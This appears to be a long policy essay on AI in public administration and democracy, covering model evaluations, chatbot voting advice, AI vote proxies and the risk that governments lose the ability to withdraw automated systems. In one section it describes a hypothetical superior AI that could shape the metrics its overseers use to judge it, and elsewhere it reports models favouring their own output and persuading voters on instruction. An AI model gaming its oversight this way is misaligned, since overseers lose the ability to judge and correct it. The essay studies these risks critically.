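The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, from November 2026, reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard tests. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the key findings. They also preferred their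 own output to better work by people.

Neither test covered medicine or social policy, and a draft that scores 82 per cent may still save an expert much time. But an office can't rely on standard test scores to choose a model if two models with equal scores differ by 17 points on real work. It should try each model on questions its own experts have already answered, and have other experts grade the answers blind.

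For the six-month limit, a model could find 200 studies of how back injuries change, extract the figures and rerun the statistical analyses, and staff could check a sample of the work at each step. The experts should choose the most important studies before they see the model's list, then use that list to look for any they missed. The office should not ask the same model whether its draft or the experts' is better, or rely on a second copy of the model to catch what the first one missed.

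### A database for the overseers

Courts, legislators and campaigners can also use AI to check agencies. The Pacific Legal Foundation, an American group that litigates to limit government power, has built a database linking federal regulations to the statutes that authorise them. A language model classifies each statute as a specific instruction or a general grant of authority. McLaughlin and Scacchi, in *Navigating the Web of Agency Authority with AI*, report that 37 per cent of the more than 56,000 delegations are general. Anyone can search the results, which would have taken years to compile by hand.

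The project's creators state openly that they have a political purpose, which is to help people find regulations that may be unlawful and to promote deregulation. That is a reason to examine how the project produced its classifications, though it does not make them wrong. McLaughlin and Scacchi (2025) explain in their working paper, *Introduction to the Nondelegation Project (Beta), Version 1.0*, that they first sorted statutes into specific, general and hybrid, then counted the hybrids as general, which raises the share of delegations that look vague.

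The version of Gemini used for the database scored 94 per cent on a test of only 18 statutes. If that means 17 right answers out of 18, its true accuracy could be as low as 73 per cent, even if the 18 were typical. About 15,000 of the 56,000 classifications could then be wrong. A lawyer can use the database to find a statute worth reading, but should read it before telling a court that Congress gave an agency too much power.

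The database also starts from existing regulations, so it cannot reveal duties that Congress imposed but an agency never carried out. A group that wanted stronger regulation could use similar software to start with each statutory duty and check for a rule that fulfils it.

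## Automated systems in the work of voters and legislators

Delegation begins with voters, who have even less time for research than an official with sixty files. A warehouse worker has one evening to find out which of eight parties would stop making disabled people prove every year that they are still ill. She could read eight manifestos, vote as her trade union recommends, or ask a chatbot.

### When a shortcut is good enough

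In 1988 Californians voted on five competing proposals to reform car insurance, after campaigns that cost more than $80 million. Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed voters and found that those who knew little about the proposals, but knew the insurance industry's position, voted much like well-informed voters. Voters can use a party label in the same way, to predict roughly what a candidate will do. A party has a reason to keep its promises, because breaking them damages a reputation it needs at the next election.

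In *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins worked out when voters can safely rely on advice in place of detailed information. Lupia (2004) sets out the model. A voter is competent if she makes the choice she would have made with more information. An adviser, who may lie, tells her which of two options is better for her. She will be persuaded only if she believes the adviser knows something useful and is more likely than not to share her interests. Those beliefs normally have to be correct for her choice to be competent.

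Suppose the two options look equally good to her. The adviser knows the answer with probability k and shares her interests with probability c. An informed adviser tells the truth if their interests agree and lies if they conflict, while an uninformed one does no better than a coin. If she follows the advice, she chooses correctly with probability

kc + (1 − k)/2

With k at 0.8 and c at 0.9, she is right 82 per cent of the time. If c falls to 0.3, she is right only 34 per cent of the time and would do better to toss the coin. Outside forces can make up for an adviser's doubtful motives. If a fact-checker replaced half of this adviser's statements with the truth, she would be right 67 per cent of the time. A penalty for lying can also help. So can a requirement that speaking visibly take effort or money, since an adviser who still speaks probably cares about the result.

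Lupia and McCubbins tested this on volunteers who earned a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly. Some had an adviser who earned money when they were right, and others had an adviser who earned money when they were wrong. The volunteers tended to follow advice when the model predicted that they would. In a survey of 1,464 people, a talk-show host's opinion on prison spending influenced those who believed that the host was knowledgeable and that they usually agreed with the host. Sharing the host's ideology mattered mainly because it affected those two beliefs.

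### A chatbot as an adviser

The union does well on these conditions. It knows about disability payments, it mostly wants what the worker wants, and it would lose members if it misled them. Chatbots are harder to judge, but voters already use them. Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly*, reports that before the May 2026 local elections, nearly 5 per cent of British voters had used one to decide how to vote. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026) describes a Californian who faced 61 candidates for governor, uploaded his ballot to Claude, and filled it in within half an hour.

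Chatbots have plenty of material on national parties but much less on town council candidates. In 2026 a Dutch minister had to answer questions in parliament about AI voting aids that recommended parties that were not standing (Tweede Kamer, 2026).

A chatbot's interests are harder to assess, because they are really those of the people who build it or try to influence it. A developer may sell advertising or favour a party, and American campaigns have begun publishing material in formats that chatbots are more likely to use, such as bullet points. A voter may also mistake a chatbot's agreement for shared interests. David Rand, who studies political persuasion at Cornell University, told the newspaper that AI tends to mirror its users' views. Developers also face little penalty for bad advice, since a voter rarely finds out that she chose the wrong party. The remaining safeguard is to check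 the advice. A voter can follow the chatbot's links, and somebody independent can test its advice on thousands of invented voters.

Warnings about bias can't replace such tests. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue truthfully for the view most economists hold. ChatGPT was less persuasive to participants who had first read that its training data favoured the opposing party. Lupia and McCubbins would predict this, but the warning had not made ChatGPT's arguments any worse. A voter who hears only whether a chatbot is biased or neutral may therefore reject good advice or accept bad advice.

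### How good the advice is

Before the Dutch general election of October 2025, the data protection authority compared four chatbots with two established online voting guides. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that, although fifteen parties were in contention, the same two took first place in over 56 per cent of cases, and in over 80 per cent with one chatbot. According to Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025), the far-right PVV came top in 30 per cent of cases and the green-left alliance in 25 per cent, so the chatbots were steering many kinds of voters towards two opposing parties. Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026) gave ChatGPT and Gemini sets of beliefs that matched the positions of Hungarian parties, and found neither gave reliable guidance.

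A German test was more favourable. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash the policy views and priorities of 6,022 survey respondents. Most of them would have ended up with a party closer to their views if they had followed its advice. People with little education or interest in politics stood to gain the most. But Gemini recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as a standard matching formula did, and hardly ever recommended two of the left-wing parties.

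The German study tested whether the advice was better than what voters do unaided. This is a lower standard than agreeing with a good voting guide, and advice can meet it and still be distorted. The guides are not neutral either. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) cites research on Smartvote, a Swiss guide, showing that small choices about the questions and the measure of similarity can substantially change its recommendations. Guides differ from the advice in that they can publish their questions and formulas, so anyone can recalculate the results.

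### What the advice does to voters

Chatbots that draw on a vetted source seem to inform people without steering them toward a particular vote. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher (2025) randomly gave Californians either the official voter guide or a chatbot based on it, shortly before the November 2024 referendums. Chatbot users answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident, but the researchers found no clear effect on turnout or on how people voted. In Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, 2,474 voters in California and Texas took part in a similar experiment. Those who used the AI guide reported a closer match between their policy views and their chosen candidates than those who used their own preferred sources.

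A chatbot instructed to persuade has a much larger effect. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* reports four experiments in which people exchanged a few messages with a model that argued for one side. Among more than 2,300 Americans, a model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of typical campaign advertisements. A model supporting Donald Trump moved Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland the shifts were about ten points, according to The Doctor Will See You Now, a health news site. About a third of the effect lasted more than a month.

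These are changes in stated preference, and far fewer people would have changed their vote. The models also had instructions that ordinary chatbots lack. But a developer could add such instructions without users noticing, so the worker has to trust the developer's motives as well as the model's knowledge.

In March 2026 Brazil's electoral court banned chatbots from giving voting advice. Erikson thinks the ban goes too far, because conventional voting guides mainly attract educated people who already follow politics. Erikson would instead require disclosure of political advertising and independent audits. That seems the better policy, at least where auditors can publish how often each chatbot recommends each party to the same set of test voters.

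### Letting software cast the vote

Some proposals go beyond advice. Since 2018 the physicist César Hidalgo has argued that every citizen could have a software agent that learns their views and votes on individual bills on their behalf. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) discusses a milder version, in which AI helps people find a like-minded person to vote in their place. Other proposals would use AI to represent people who would otherwise abstain.

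Such a proxy has to predict what its owner wants. In 2023 Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early language model, short profiles of Americans from election surveys, and it predicted their presidential votes with 85 to 89 per cent accuracy. But the profiles included party and ideology, and most people could have guessed the vote from those. Predicting views on particular policies is harder. In a 2024 study of Brazilians by Jairo Gudiño, Umberto Grandi and Hidalgo, models did so with 69 to 76 per cent accuracy. Newer models may do better, but when Joon Sung Park and colleagues repeated a survey after two weeks, even the participants matched their own earlier answers only about 81 per cent of the time.

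Suppose a million people vote in a referendum, 510,000 for Yes and 490,000 for No, and all of them use proxies that are wrong 15 per cent of the time. If the mistakes are independent and equally common on both sides, the proxies turn 76,500 Yes votes into No and 73,500 No votes into Yes. Yes still wins, with 507,000 votes. An error rate of e multiplies the expected margin by 1 − 2e, so here the margin shrinks from 20,000 to 14,000. Chance would rarely move the count by more than about a thousand votes, but in a village of 1,000 people split 510 to 490, it would make Yes lose about one time in four.

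The result is much more fragile if the mistakes lean one way.

| Yes voters misread | No voters misread | Overall error rate | Votes recorded for Yes | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 15% | 507,000 | Yes |
| 16% | 14% | 15% | 497,000 | No |
| 7% | 3% | 5% | 489,000 | No |

The proxy in the last row makes a third as many mistakes as the one in the first, yet it reverses the result. Adding more voters would not correct this, because the model's errors favor the same side for everyone who uses it. If only one voter in five used the proxy in the second row, and those voters were typical of the electorate, it would shift 2,600 votes and Yes would still win.

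A lean of this size is also hard to detect. Measuring a gap of two percentage points with a margin of error of two points takes about 2,450 voters from each side, all willing to reveal how they would have voted. After a secret ballot, nobody can compare the proxies' votes with what their owners wanted. The voting rule can reduce the damage in some cases. *Generative AI voting*, which simulated AI representatives in American presidential elections and a city's vote on local projects, found that fairer counting methods made the collective result more resilient to the representatives' biases. A yes-or-no referendum leaves little choice of counting method. The simplest safeguard is for each voter to read the proposed ballot and cast it personally, so that the proxy only advises.

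### Drafting what a group can accept

Deliberation is supposed to reduce the disagreement that voting records. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the Habermas Machine, a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes down an opinion on a question. A language model drafts several statements that the group might accept, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule selects a winner from the predicted rankings. The members then criticise the winning draft, and the system revises it.

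More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statement to one by a human mediator 56 per cent of the time, though the mediators were other participants, not professionals. Participants' views also moved closer together, which did not happen when people only exchanged opinions. Larger exercises have followed, including one in early 2025 in which almost 8,000 residents of the area around Bowling Green, Kentucky, submitted and voted on ideas for its future. Software from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, summarised where they agreed.

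Revel and Pénigaud would not let such summaries bind the public, partly because every method involves a choice about what makes a statement representative. An opinion poll rests on the assumption that a small random sample can represent everybody. *Bridging* methods favour statements that appeal to people who otherwise disagree.

For example, suppose 100 residents are asked how often the office should review disability awards. Of these, 70 have never claimed a disability payment and 30 have.

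| Statement | Non-claimants who agree | Claimants who agree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every award each year | 66 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 66 |
| Review only conditions likely to improve | 40 of 70 | 20 of 30 | 60 |

A simple count selects the first statement, and a bridging rule selects the second. Both calculations are correct, and more data would not show which statement the group "really" wants. The Habermas Machine adds another uncertainty because it chooses between drafts using predicted rankings, and those predictions could be biased in one direction, as a proxy's can.

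This argument against binding statements is incomplete, because elections also depend on contestable rules. Two electoral systems can turn the same votes into different parliaments. But a legislature has enacted the electoral rule in advance, and the people who win under it must answer for what they do next. Engelsberg Ideas' *The classical key to the AI revolution* makes the related point that democracy is a process of collective decision in which citizens act and are accountable, and that identifying their judgements is not enough. Wichers, in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, objects to the search for common ground because democracy was never meant to resolve all disagreements. A statement that everyone accepts may also be empty. All 100 residents would probably agree that reviews should be fair, but the office would still not know when to hold one.

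An AI-drafted statement can still be useful as a proposal. Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion recommended a change that went to a national referendum. The statement could go to voters or a parliament in the same way, along with the strongest objections to it and the rejected drafts.

### AI in legislatures

Legislators have long relied on staff to draft text, summarise documents and answer letters, and AI now does part of each job. In 2025 the US House of Representatives began giving thousands of staff access to Microsoft's Copilot, which it had banned the year before. The same year, Italy's Chamber of Deputies presented AI tools, including one that helps members write amendments and another that answers citizens' questions about members' work. The Japanese party Team Mirai uses AI to explain bills and collect the public's suggestions. It won 11 seats in the lower house in 2026 with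 3.8 million votes, according to *Synthetic political actors*.

Summarising evidence may be the most valuable use for a member with few staff. Špecián points out that a language model is available at any hour, can explain one discipline's findings in another's terms, and has no career to protect. To guard against one-sided advice, he suggests having models debate each other and supply dissenting opinions, and training members to ask better questions. The opposing case should come from a different model or, better, from someone who disagrees with the bill. Members also need a choice of supplier, so that they don't have to rely on government-supplied assistants like those in Albania's plan.

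Drafting carries a different risk, because software can produce more text than a parliament has time to consider. In 2015, before language models were useful for this, the Italian senator Roberto Calderoli used a program to generate about 82 million amendments to a constitutional bill, purely to obstruct it. A chamber can protect itself by limiting how many amendments each member may propose and requiring the member to explain each one. For example, a member who wants to change "must" to "may" in the rules on ending payments should be able to describe what officials and their software would then do differently.

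Constituents also get AI-written replies. In August 2025 the British MP Mark Sewards launched a chatbot that answers constituents in an imitation of his voice. Poor quality is no longer the main problem with such replies. In *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, a model answered questions from a BBC debate programme in the style of the politicians on the panel, and 948 British participants rated its answers above the politicians' own on all three qualities. A constituent therefore can't infer from a thoughtful letter that her representative has thought about her concern.

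This hardly matters if the warehouse worker only wants to know which form to send and gets the right answer, but it matters a great deal if she writes that annual reviews are making her ill. She wants her letter to change somebody's mind, and a chatbot that replies with sympathy and files it prevents that. Members can't read every letter, but they can read a random sample each week, along with any that describe a problem the office's categories don't cover.

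Representatives may therefore delegate searching for evidence, writing first drafts and sending routine replies. They still have to decide how to vote, understand the main reasons well enough to defend them under questioning, and hear from some of the people affected. A useful test is whether a member could answer an opponent's unexpected question about the bill without the system's help. Many members would have failed this test long before AI, but a parliament can at least ask them such questions.

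### Electing a system

A few candidates have promised to let a program make their decisions if elected. In 2024, "AI Steve" came last of eight in a British constituency with 179 votes, and "VIC" came fourth of six in an American mayoral election with 327. In both cases a person stood on the program's behalf because the law required a human candidate. If either candidate had won, it is not obvious that the voters would have authorised the program to make decisions.

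Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, imagines a program called Landru that makes better policies than politicians and follows public opinion more closely. Citizens vote in a referendum to let it decide everything. Slater accepts, for the sake of argument, that citizens would get good laws they would have approved of, but thinks they would lose something by no longer making the laws themselves. On Slater's account, self-government requires the public to keep authorising what is done, so one referendum is not enough. The public must also have access to the reasons for what is done, in a form that at least some citizens can understand and explain to the rest.

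This argument rules out a single vote for a program that its supplier will later retrain, since voters would be approving decisions by something they had never seen. A human candidate may change too, but parliament and the press can ask the candidate why. The argument leaves open whether an election could authorise a system under other conditions. Slater allows that AI could draft laws if the public had a say on them and could learn why the system preferred them to the alternatives.

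The opposing claim, that voters may use whatever aid they like, is right about a voter's own ballot. She answers to nobody for her vote and may follow her union, her sister or a horoscope. A state that allowed only approved reasons for voting would be choosing its own electorate. It can still regulate what suppliers of voting aids conceal without telling voters whom to believe.

The member of parliament a warehouse worker elects does not have the same freedom she has, because the member's vote also binds people who chose someone else. Germany's Basic Law makes members of parliament subject only to their conscience and not bound by instructions, so a member's promise to obey a program would have no legal force there. If the program recommended cutting disability payments, the member would still have to decide whether to vote for the cut, and the worker could demand the member's own reasons.

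## Keeping the ability to take decisions back

Suppose parliament votes to stop the benefits office from deciding claims by computer and to require that officials decide every claim instead. The vote revokes the delegation in law, but the office cannot comply because it has few officials left who know how to decide claims.

### Six officials instead of sixty-one

An office can reach this position through sensible decisions. It made the fewest mistakes when officials decided only the 10,000 claims from people with irregular incomes, which is work for about six people. A director who follows that result will let the other 55 go. The remaining six can work 9,900 hours a year between them. If the system then has to stop, and each claim takes an hour, they would need about ten years to decide the 100,000 claims that arrive every year.

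Hiring helps only slowly, because the six must also train the recruits. Suppose each official can train two recruits a year by giving up half their working time, and recruits decide nothing until they are trained. The office would then have 18 trained officials after one year, 54 after two and 61 after three. It would recover much faster if it had kept more people.

| Officials kept | Trained officials after one year | Claims waiting after three years |
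|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18 | 194,000 |
| 12 | 36 | 140,000 |
| 20 | 60 | 84,000 |

Even 61 officials can only keep up with new claims, so the backlog would remain until the office hired more.

Officials who stay can also lose the skill of making decisions without the system. That is a risk at Services Australia, where pension staff learned to rely on a program that the agency has not yet managed to replace.

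Rules can also change to suit the software. If Australia switched off its home-care algorithm, the law would still require officials to follow the same method by hand until the rules changed.

A supplier gains bargaining power once the officials are gone. Rehiring all 55 at $60 an hour would cost about $5.4 million a year, so a supplier that charged $1 million in the first contract could ask for $5 million in the next and still be cheaper. Only a rival supplier would hold the price down, and a rival can't easily bid if the first one holds the office's records in a format nobody else can read.

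### The competence-control dilemma

In 2020 the political scientists Kenneth Abbott, Philipp Genschel, Duncan Snidal and Bernhard Zangl described a more general form of this problem, the *competence-control dilemma*. A government that can't do something itself enlists an agent that can. The more capable the agent, the harder it is to direct or dismiss, because the government can't easily correct work it doesn't understand or do without an agent whose abilities it lacks. The government can tighten its control with detailed instructions and narrow powers, but these may stop the agent from using the ability the government chose it for. *The competence–control dilemma and the institutional design of European Union agencies* (Rittberger 2024) applies the idea to the many bodies that EU member states rely on to regulate their common market.

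The benefits office would face the dilemma if its system forecast recovery from patterns in medical scans that no official could interpret. Forbidding the use of scans would make the forecasts easier to check but less accurate. Wuttke and colleagues expect the problem to grow with use. They call the result "failure by success", in which early gains encourage a government to hand over more work and the loss of control shows only later.

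The dilemma combines two difficulties that can occur separately. A system may be more capable than the people who use it, and they may be unable to replace it. The Australian pension program is no more capable than its users, but the agency can't yet replace it. A small hospital can end its arrangement with a visiting surgeon who is far more skilled than anyone on its staff, if other surgeons are available. An office should therefore ask separately whether it can judge the system's work and whether anyone else could do that work next month.

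### Overseeing a more capable agent

Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly equal mental ability. John Rawls required that citizens be able to follow the reasons for the use of political power. Philip Pettit holds that people are free only if they can contest what the powerful do to them, which requires them to recognise when an interference is arbitrary. Even Joseph Raz, who would let people follow an authority whose reasoning they can't reconstruct, requires that they be able to assess its record.

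Rost applies these requirements to an imagined AI system far more capable than any human institution, with limited powers and good intentions, and compares it with a central bank. Legislators may not follow the bank's reasoning, but they can question its governor, see whether inflation is on target, and wait for the government to appoint somebody else. If one of these checks is weak, the others still work. With the imagined system, they would all weaken together, because each depends on overseers being able to judge the system's work. Its track record might not help either, since the system could foresee and shape the figures by which people judged it.

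Rost distinguishes reasoning that is hidden from reasoning that people could not follow even if they saw all of it. Better tools might solve the first problem, but not the second.

Rost applies tests from democratic theory to an imagined system defined as beyond human understanding, so the system fails some of them largely by definition. A critic might therefore say that Rost has assumed the conclusion. Rost replies that the tests are not rigged, because existing institutions get mixed results on them. Those results show that the tests can be passed, but they don't remove the problem with the definition. The argument is more useful as an account of what oversight needs.

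The example of courts suggests that a democracy can take decisions back without being as capable as the institution that makes them. Central banks are easier to judge by results, such as the inflation rate. No similar figure shows whether a court is deciding well, but judges publish reasons that other lawyers can follow. A higher court can reverse their decisions, and parliament can usually change the statute. Many qualified people outside courts and central banks could also take over the work.

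A system can therefore be far more able than the people overseeing it if they can check its answers, as when a proof checker verifies the proof of a theorem that no mathematician could have proved. The gap becomes dangerous when people can check neither the results nor the reasons. An official deciding whether the warehouse worker can "reasonably" be expected to work is in that position if they depend on a model's explanation, which may not give the real reasons for its answer. Rost similarly suggests confining a far superior system to areas where people can assess the outcomes.

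### Approval by brushstroke

An agent can also gain control without being cleverer than its principal. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) uses imperial China as a model for this. In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of prime minister to hold all executive power himself. No emperor could deal with every document the provinces sent, so a secretariat came to attach a proposed reply to each one. The emperor could approve a draft with a stroke of the brush, but to reject it he had to study the matter and write his own reply. In practice the drafts became the decisions, although nobody had taken any formal power from the emperor.

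An official with sixty recommendations to clear by Friday is in much the same position, and automation bias makes approval even easier. The office could keep all 61 officials and still lose the ability to decide claims, because they would have spent years only approving recommendations.

Niu also looked for signs of this in ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. When a country had put more of its public services online, a public database was less likely to record any AI failure there the following year. Niu suggests that digital administrations may absorb failures before the public hears of them. The evidence is weak because it consists of 80 observations, the main estimate falls just short of statistical significance, and a second method that reaches it uses only six of the countries. Niu acknowledges that the record would look the same if these governments had simply made fewer mistakes.

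Many American judges also rely on drafts, since their clerks write the first version of an opinion. But the clerks usually leave after a year or two, and the judge has already heard from the losing side what a one-sided draft would omit. Members of a central bank's committee often vote by name and can publish their disagreement. The Ming emperor lacked these checks because he relied on a single secretariat and had no opposing side to tell him what its drafts left out.

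Several of Niu's remedies would provide some opposition. The system would log the documents it found but left out, an official would have to inspect the evidence before approving a serious decision, and each recommendation would come with the case against it. The log may be the most valuable, because it could show the official that the system had found the warehouse worker's hospital letter and ranked it too low to use.

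### Whether the public minds

Wuttke and colleagues used a survey experiment in the United Kingdom to test how people react to these problems. They recruited a sample that resembled the population in sex, age and political affiliation, and analysed the answers of 1,198 people. Each participant read three descriptions of government at work, on tax returns, welfare claims and bail, and answered the same questions after each.

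Each participant read a randomly assigned version of each description. In one version, officials did the work. In another, AI did it, and the text described only the benefits, such as faster refunds and lower costs. Three more versions described the same benefits but each added a different problem: the government could no longer manage without the AI, people could not effectively challenge its decisions, or nobody could tell how it reached them.

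| Version | Trust in government | Sense of lost control (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, benefits only | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI, with dependency | Below 3.21 | 5.43 |
| AI, hard to challenge | Below 3.21 | 5.36 |
| AI, hard to understand | Below 3.21 | 5.43 |

Even the favourable description made people feel they were losing control, although it also raised their trust. When the text mentioned dependency, the share who felt this way rose from 45 to 82 per cent. Among those who read about any of the three problems, between 66 and 71 per cent wanted the state to use less AI. The results were similar for tax, welfare and bail.

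The wording of the descriptions limits what these numbers mean. The version with officials described slow work and careless mistakes, while the favourable AI version mentioned no drawbacks, so the extra trust may have been for a quick and accurate service, whoever provides it. The text on dependency in tax administration also described systematic errors that the AI had recently made with self-employed people's returns, and said that nobody left in the office could find the cause. The tax version about challenging decisions referred to "an anonymous machine", and one of the questions afterwards was whether "anonymous forces" made the decisions that affect people's lives.

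No version of the experiment described a government that had kept trained staff or could switch the system off, so the results can't show whether such safeguards would restore the sense of control.

It is also uncertain how well reactions to an imagined office predict reactions to a real one. Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, sent 3,002 fictitious applications to German employers offering apprenticeships. Eight weeks later they asked the same employers to judge nearly identical applicants in a survey, and 480 completed it. The survey results poorly matched what the employers had done, even when the researchers left out respondents who made little effort or tended to give socially acceptable answers. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*,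 had more success with decisions on whether to grant immigrants citizenship. Their best survey design, which showed two applicants side by side, came within 2 percentage points of the real effects on average.

Both studies compared what people said in surveys with what they did. Wuttke and colleagues measured opinions and do not claim to predict how anyone would vote. Their results are good evidence that descriptions of dependency alarm people, but poor evidence of how the warehouse worker would feel about a real system that had paid her correctly for three years.

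Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment, but related studies suggest something similar. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a German experiment by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich, in which people considered AI more legitimate when it supported human decision-makers than when it replaced them. The University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* reports that people in American and British experiments expressed less trust in democratic institutions after being told that AI replaces jobs. OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that most people in a 2025 survey were sceptical of government AI, though many were neutral or did not know. Opinion may therefore change a good deal as people gain experience with government AI.

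A sense of control is also different from actual control. An office could increase people's sense of control with a reassuring leaflet even if it had just dismissed its last trained official.

### Systems that governments withdrew

In 2020, England took four days to withdraw an algorithm that set A-level grades. The pandemic had stopped school examinations, so teachers estimated their pupils' grades and the examinations regulator adjusted them with a statistical model, which lowered almost 40 per cent of them. After protests, the government dropped the model and used the teachers' grades. It could do this quickly because every school had already submitted them. As a result, the share of top grades rose from about 28 per cent to about 38 per cent, and universities had to find places for more students than they had planned for.

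Indiana had a much harder time. In 2006 it gave IBM a ten-year contract worth more than $1 billion to modernise how it decided welfare claims, replacing local caseworkers with call centres and electronic files. About 1,500 state employees moved to a subcontractor. After many complaints about lost documents and wrongful refusals, the state cancelled the contract in 2009 and brought back more face-to-face help. The state and IBM sued each other, and after years of litigation a court ordered IBM to pay a net $78 million.

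These sums only partly show what withdrawal costs. Court awards and settlements, such as the A$1.2 billion for Robodebt, mostly reflect the harm or the breach of contract. A minister considering switching off a system also needs to know what it would cost to do the work another way, and governments seldom publish that.

### Keeping a way back

An office can prepare for withdrawal before it needs to withdraw anything. Four safeguards preserve different parts of the ability.

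| Safeguard | What it preserves | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Officials decide a share of claims | People who can do the work and teach it | Managers cut the share a little every year |
| An expiry date | An occasion to reconsider | Parliament renews because payments would otherwise stop |
| Rehearsed shutdowns | Evidence that the office can manage | The office chooses a quiet week and borrows staff |
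| Rights to data and code | The freedom to change supplier | Nobody in the office can use what it receives |

Having officials keep deciding a share of claims is the most expensive option. Twenty officials can decide 33,000 claims a year, so they could take the 10,000 from people with irregular incomes and a random 23,000 of the rest. The 14 officials beyond the original six would cost about $1.4 million a year. Having officials decide the 23,000 ordinary claims would also add about 1,300 mistakes a year, because officials get 8 per cent of such claims wrong and the system only about 2.2 per cent.

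The office can avoid most of these mistakes by making the parallel run permanent for these 23,000 claims. If officials and the system make mistakes independently, they will disagree about one claim in ten, and settling those claims before any letter goes out takes between one and two extra staff posts. The run also tests the system continuously, which the office would otherwise have to pay for separately. A smaller reserve is enough for work that a recruit can learn in a week, such as adding up payslips.

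Expiry dates are easy to adopt, but they have a poor record when nothing else supports them. Rost notes that Rome appointed dictators in emergencies for at most six months, and that Cincinnatus resigned after 16 days in 458 BC. The arrangement depended on the dictator living among people who could make him regret staying. Modern emergency powers have tended to outlast their emergencies, because the means of ending them are weaker than the means of granting them. If letting the system's authority expire would stop disability payments, a parliament will renew it. The act could allow renewal only if the office has recently shown that it can work without the system.

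A rehearsed shutdown would provide that evidence. In an ordinary week about 1,900 claims arrive, and 20 officials can decide about 635 of them. They should start with the people who have no other income. When the system is switched back on, it can clear the rest within hours, so the exercise delays most claims by only a few days. Officials may also discover that they no longer have passwords for the hospital records, or that the only current list of rules is inside the software. An auditor should choose the week, so that the office can't prepare for it specially.

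The contract should give the office rights to the claim records, settings, logs and test cases, in a format another supplier can read. The office also needs the right to keep using the system at the old price while it moves to another. The developer of a large language model is unlikely to hand over the model itself, but the office can own its instructions and tests and try them on a competitor's model.

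Changing models may still change decisions. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, reports an experiment that gave four language models three moral dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. The models agreed on one dilemma, but on the other two Claude's answers were much less favourable to sacrificing anybody. Suppliers do not fully disclose the leanings they build in, so a replacement could pass every test about payslips and still interpret "reasonable" more harshly. Before switching, the office should run both models on new claims and have officials decide the cases on which they differ, which requires keeping staff who know how to decide a claim.
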